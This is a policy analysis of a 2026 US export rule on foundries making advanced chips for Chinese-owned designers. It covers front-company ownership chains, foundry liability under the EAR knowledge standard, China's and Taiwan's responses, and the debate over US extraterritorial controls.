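A group in Shenzhen that wants a 7 nm AI chip could set up a design company in Munich. A Japanese investment firm would own the Munich company, and a trust in the British Virgin Islands would own the investment firm. The trustee would have privately agreed to follow the Shenzhen group's instructions. TSMC could find the Japanese owner in a company register, and perhaps the trust with more effort, but it wouldn't find the private agreement unless someone handed it over. On paper the Munich company would have no Chinese parent, so it could become authorized and vouch for its own chips.

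TSMC's best evidence is then commercial. It can ask who pays for the wafers, what product the Munich company sells and where the finished chips go. Its engineers may also notice that the people answering their technical questions are in Shenzhen.

If TSMC misses all this, its liability depends partly on whether it had "knowledge". Under the EAR, a company has knowledge of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. BIS can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregards what it has seen or deliberately avoids finding out, so a foundry that sees warning signs and asks no questions can still be liable.

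It is less certain whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could fine a foundry that asked good questions but was deceived by its customer. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies, in the version that BIS cited in May 2026, has no knowledge condition. In its introduction to the November rule, BIS includes "knowledge" when it describes the new data-centre control, but not when it describes the existing requirement for Chinese-owned companies. That wording suggests, but does not prove, that BIS could still fine the foundry.

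| What the foundry knew about the Chinese parent | Civil fine | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after a careful check | Possible, if the requirement has no knowledge condition | No |
| It saw warning signs and ignored them | Yes | Possible, if prosecutors can prove that it acted wilfully |
| It knew the truth and shipped anyway | Yes | Yes, if prosecutors can prove that it acted wilfully |

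The check is worth doing in any case, because BIS treats a good compliance programme as a reason for a smaller fine.

A Chinese-owned designer in the United States may not need to hide its ownership, because a shipment from Taiwan to California is neither an export from the United States nor a reexport between two foreign countries, and so normally needs no BIS licence. EconoTimes reported that a week before the rule took effect, senators urged Commerce to close gaps, including those involving US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention these subsidiaries.

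### China's response

China objected on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way". Neither ministry's reported remarks mention foundries.

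China's commerce ministry's threat of countermeasures was conditional and came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). As of 7 December, China did not seem to have announced any measure in response to the rule.

China introduced rules in April 2026 that allow it to retaliate against countries that block its access to key products, according to a researcher at Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research. Yam News' *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026) reports her warning that Taiwanese engineers posted to cities such as Shanghai could face tougher enforcement and limits on leaving China. A foundry that obeys BIS by refusing a Chinese customer could therefore expose its staff to these measures. China could also target TSMC's Nanjing plant, though this would hurt the plant's Chinese customers.

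Both governments have a reason to wait. Their trade truce and BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule end on 10 January 2027, and the truce's terms on critical minerals expire on 27 January.

### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan is preparing to copy some of the American controls. In June 2026 it did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times. The prosecutors in the August server case therefore probably had to rely on other offences, such as false paperwork.

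The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that month that his ministry had begun to amend the law but first needed agreement from the national security, science and finance authorities, TechNews reported. In October he confirmed that Taiwan would put AI servers and advanced chips on its control list, but he gave no start date. Offenders could face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The controls might cover all customers in China, not just blacklisted companies such as Huawei and SMIC, according to unnamed sources in Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實* (2026).

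He linked the plan to commitments in Taiwan's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, signed in February 2026, under which Washington cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent. The ministry intends to align its regulations with the US foreign direct product rule (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). Lawmakers from the governing party have also proposed their own bill, and a legislative committee held a hearing on it on 2 November (Epoch Times Taiwan, 2026, *晶片輸陸 經濟部研議加強管制*).

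The Central News Agency reported on 6 December that the ministry was still studying the wider controls and consulting companies, and that several diversion cases had reached the judicial authorities. The ministry has not made clear whether "advanced" chips would include a 16 nm television processor, so Taiwanese law may end up narrower than BIS's presumption.

According to *黃仁勳遭美國國會盯上！* (陳雅琪, 2026), the ministry has told companies that approved foundries and packagers now need a licence if the designer is in China or one of the five added countries. This appears to describe the US rule, not a separate Taiwanese one. As reported, it omits the designer's parent company, which a foundry most needs to check when a front company places the order.

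Chinese state media have attacked the plan. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) called it an attempt to curry favour with Washington. The article also cites a Taiwanese newspaper whose industry sources expected higher compliance costs.

### South Korea and Singapore

In South Korea the worry is lost business. 이 lists six Korean companies among the 24 approved OSATs: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. They keep their approval, but it is worth less without the fast track for South-East Asia. Some of its value may return after 31 December, when designers in Japan, Europe and South Korea that have not applied for approval lose their authorized status. A count by an approved OSAT could then be their easiest route. The South Korean government does not seem to have objected publicly.

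Singapore's government has not published a clear position on foundry customers either. In early 2025, after reports of chip smuggling, ministers said that Singapore enforces export controls agreed between many countries but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. The government still expects companies in Singapore to take those rules into account, and it helped with the Megaspeed check. Foundries in Singapore mostly use older planar processes, so the rule affects the country's chip designers more than its factories.

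### Should the United States regulate foreign factories?

The main objection is that the United States is acting alone while other countries bear the cost. BIS can forbid TSMC from making a chip in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai, even if no American company takes part in the sale and Taiwanese law allows it. BIS gave foundries three days between releasing the text for public inspection and putting it into force. Taiwanese and Korean companies lose the orders, while American designers such as Qualcomm may gain some of the customers.

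American-owned companies can also avoid the new country licence for the five added countries. Yam News reports that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, which gets 20 to 25 per cent of its server business from South-East Asia, has put some orders for the region on hold until it gets licences. Those orders fall under the controls on finished AI chips, not the foundry presumption. The United States has been more flexible about sales to China. It has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to an EconoTimes headline, though the chips may not have been shipped.

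BIS answers that advanced foundries use American technology, and that Chinese companies would otherwise use factories in third countries to get round US controls. The Sophgo case strongly supports that argument for AI chips. Taiwan's slow progress since June also suggests that BIS would have waited a long time for its partners to act. But BIS's argument does not explain why Taiwan and South Korea should lose orders for television chips, and BIS has offered them no compensation.

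BIS relies instead on pressure, and may downgrade a country's status in the US export control system if that country tolerates evasion. A downgrade could directly hurt local chip designers, because their country group helps determine whether they can become authorized. Other governments can also put pressure on the US. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

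### What have companies asked for?

By early December, more than a month before the deadline, no company or trade group seemed to have published a comment on the foundry provisions. Morrison Foerster advises chip designers, foundries and OSATs to consider raising their concerns, but the specific topics it suggests are the data-centre threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites.

The Semiconductor Industry Association requested an exemption for small chips in 2025. Foundries also have good reason to ask for a clear definition of "ultimate parent" and for protection from fines if a customer deceives them despite a documented check. To show how much the rule costs them, they would have to describe particular customers and orders. BIS accepts such details in confidential comments if the company also files a public version without them, so the best evidence on halted phone and television chips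 may never become public.
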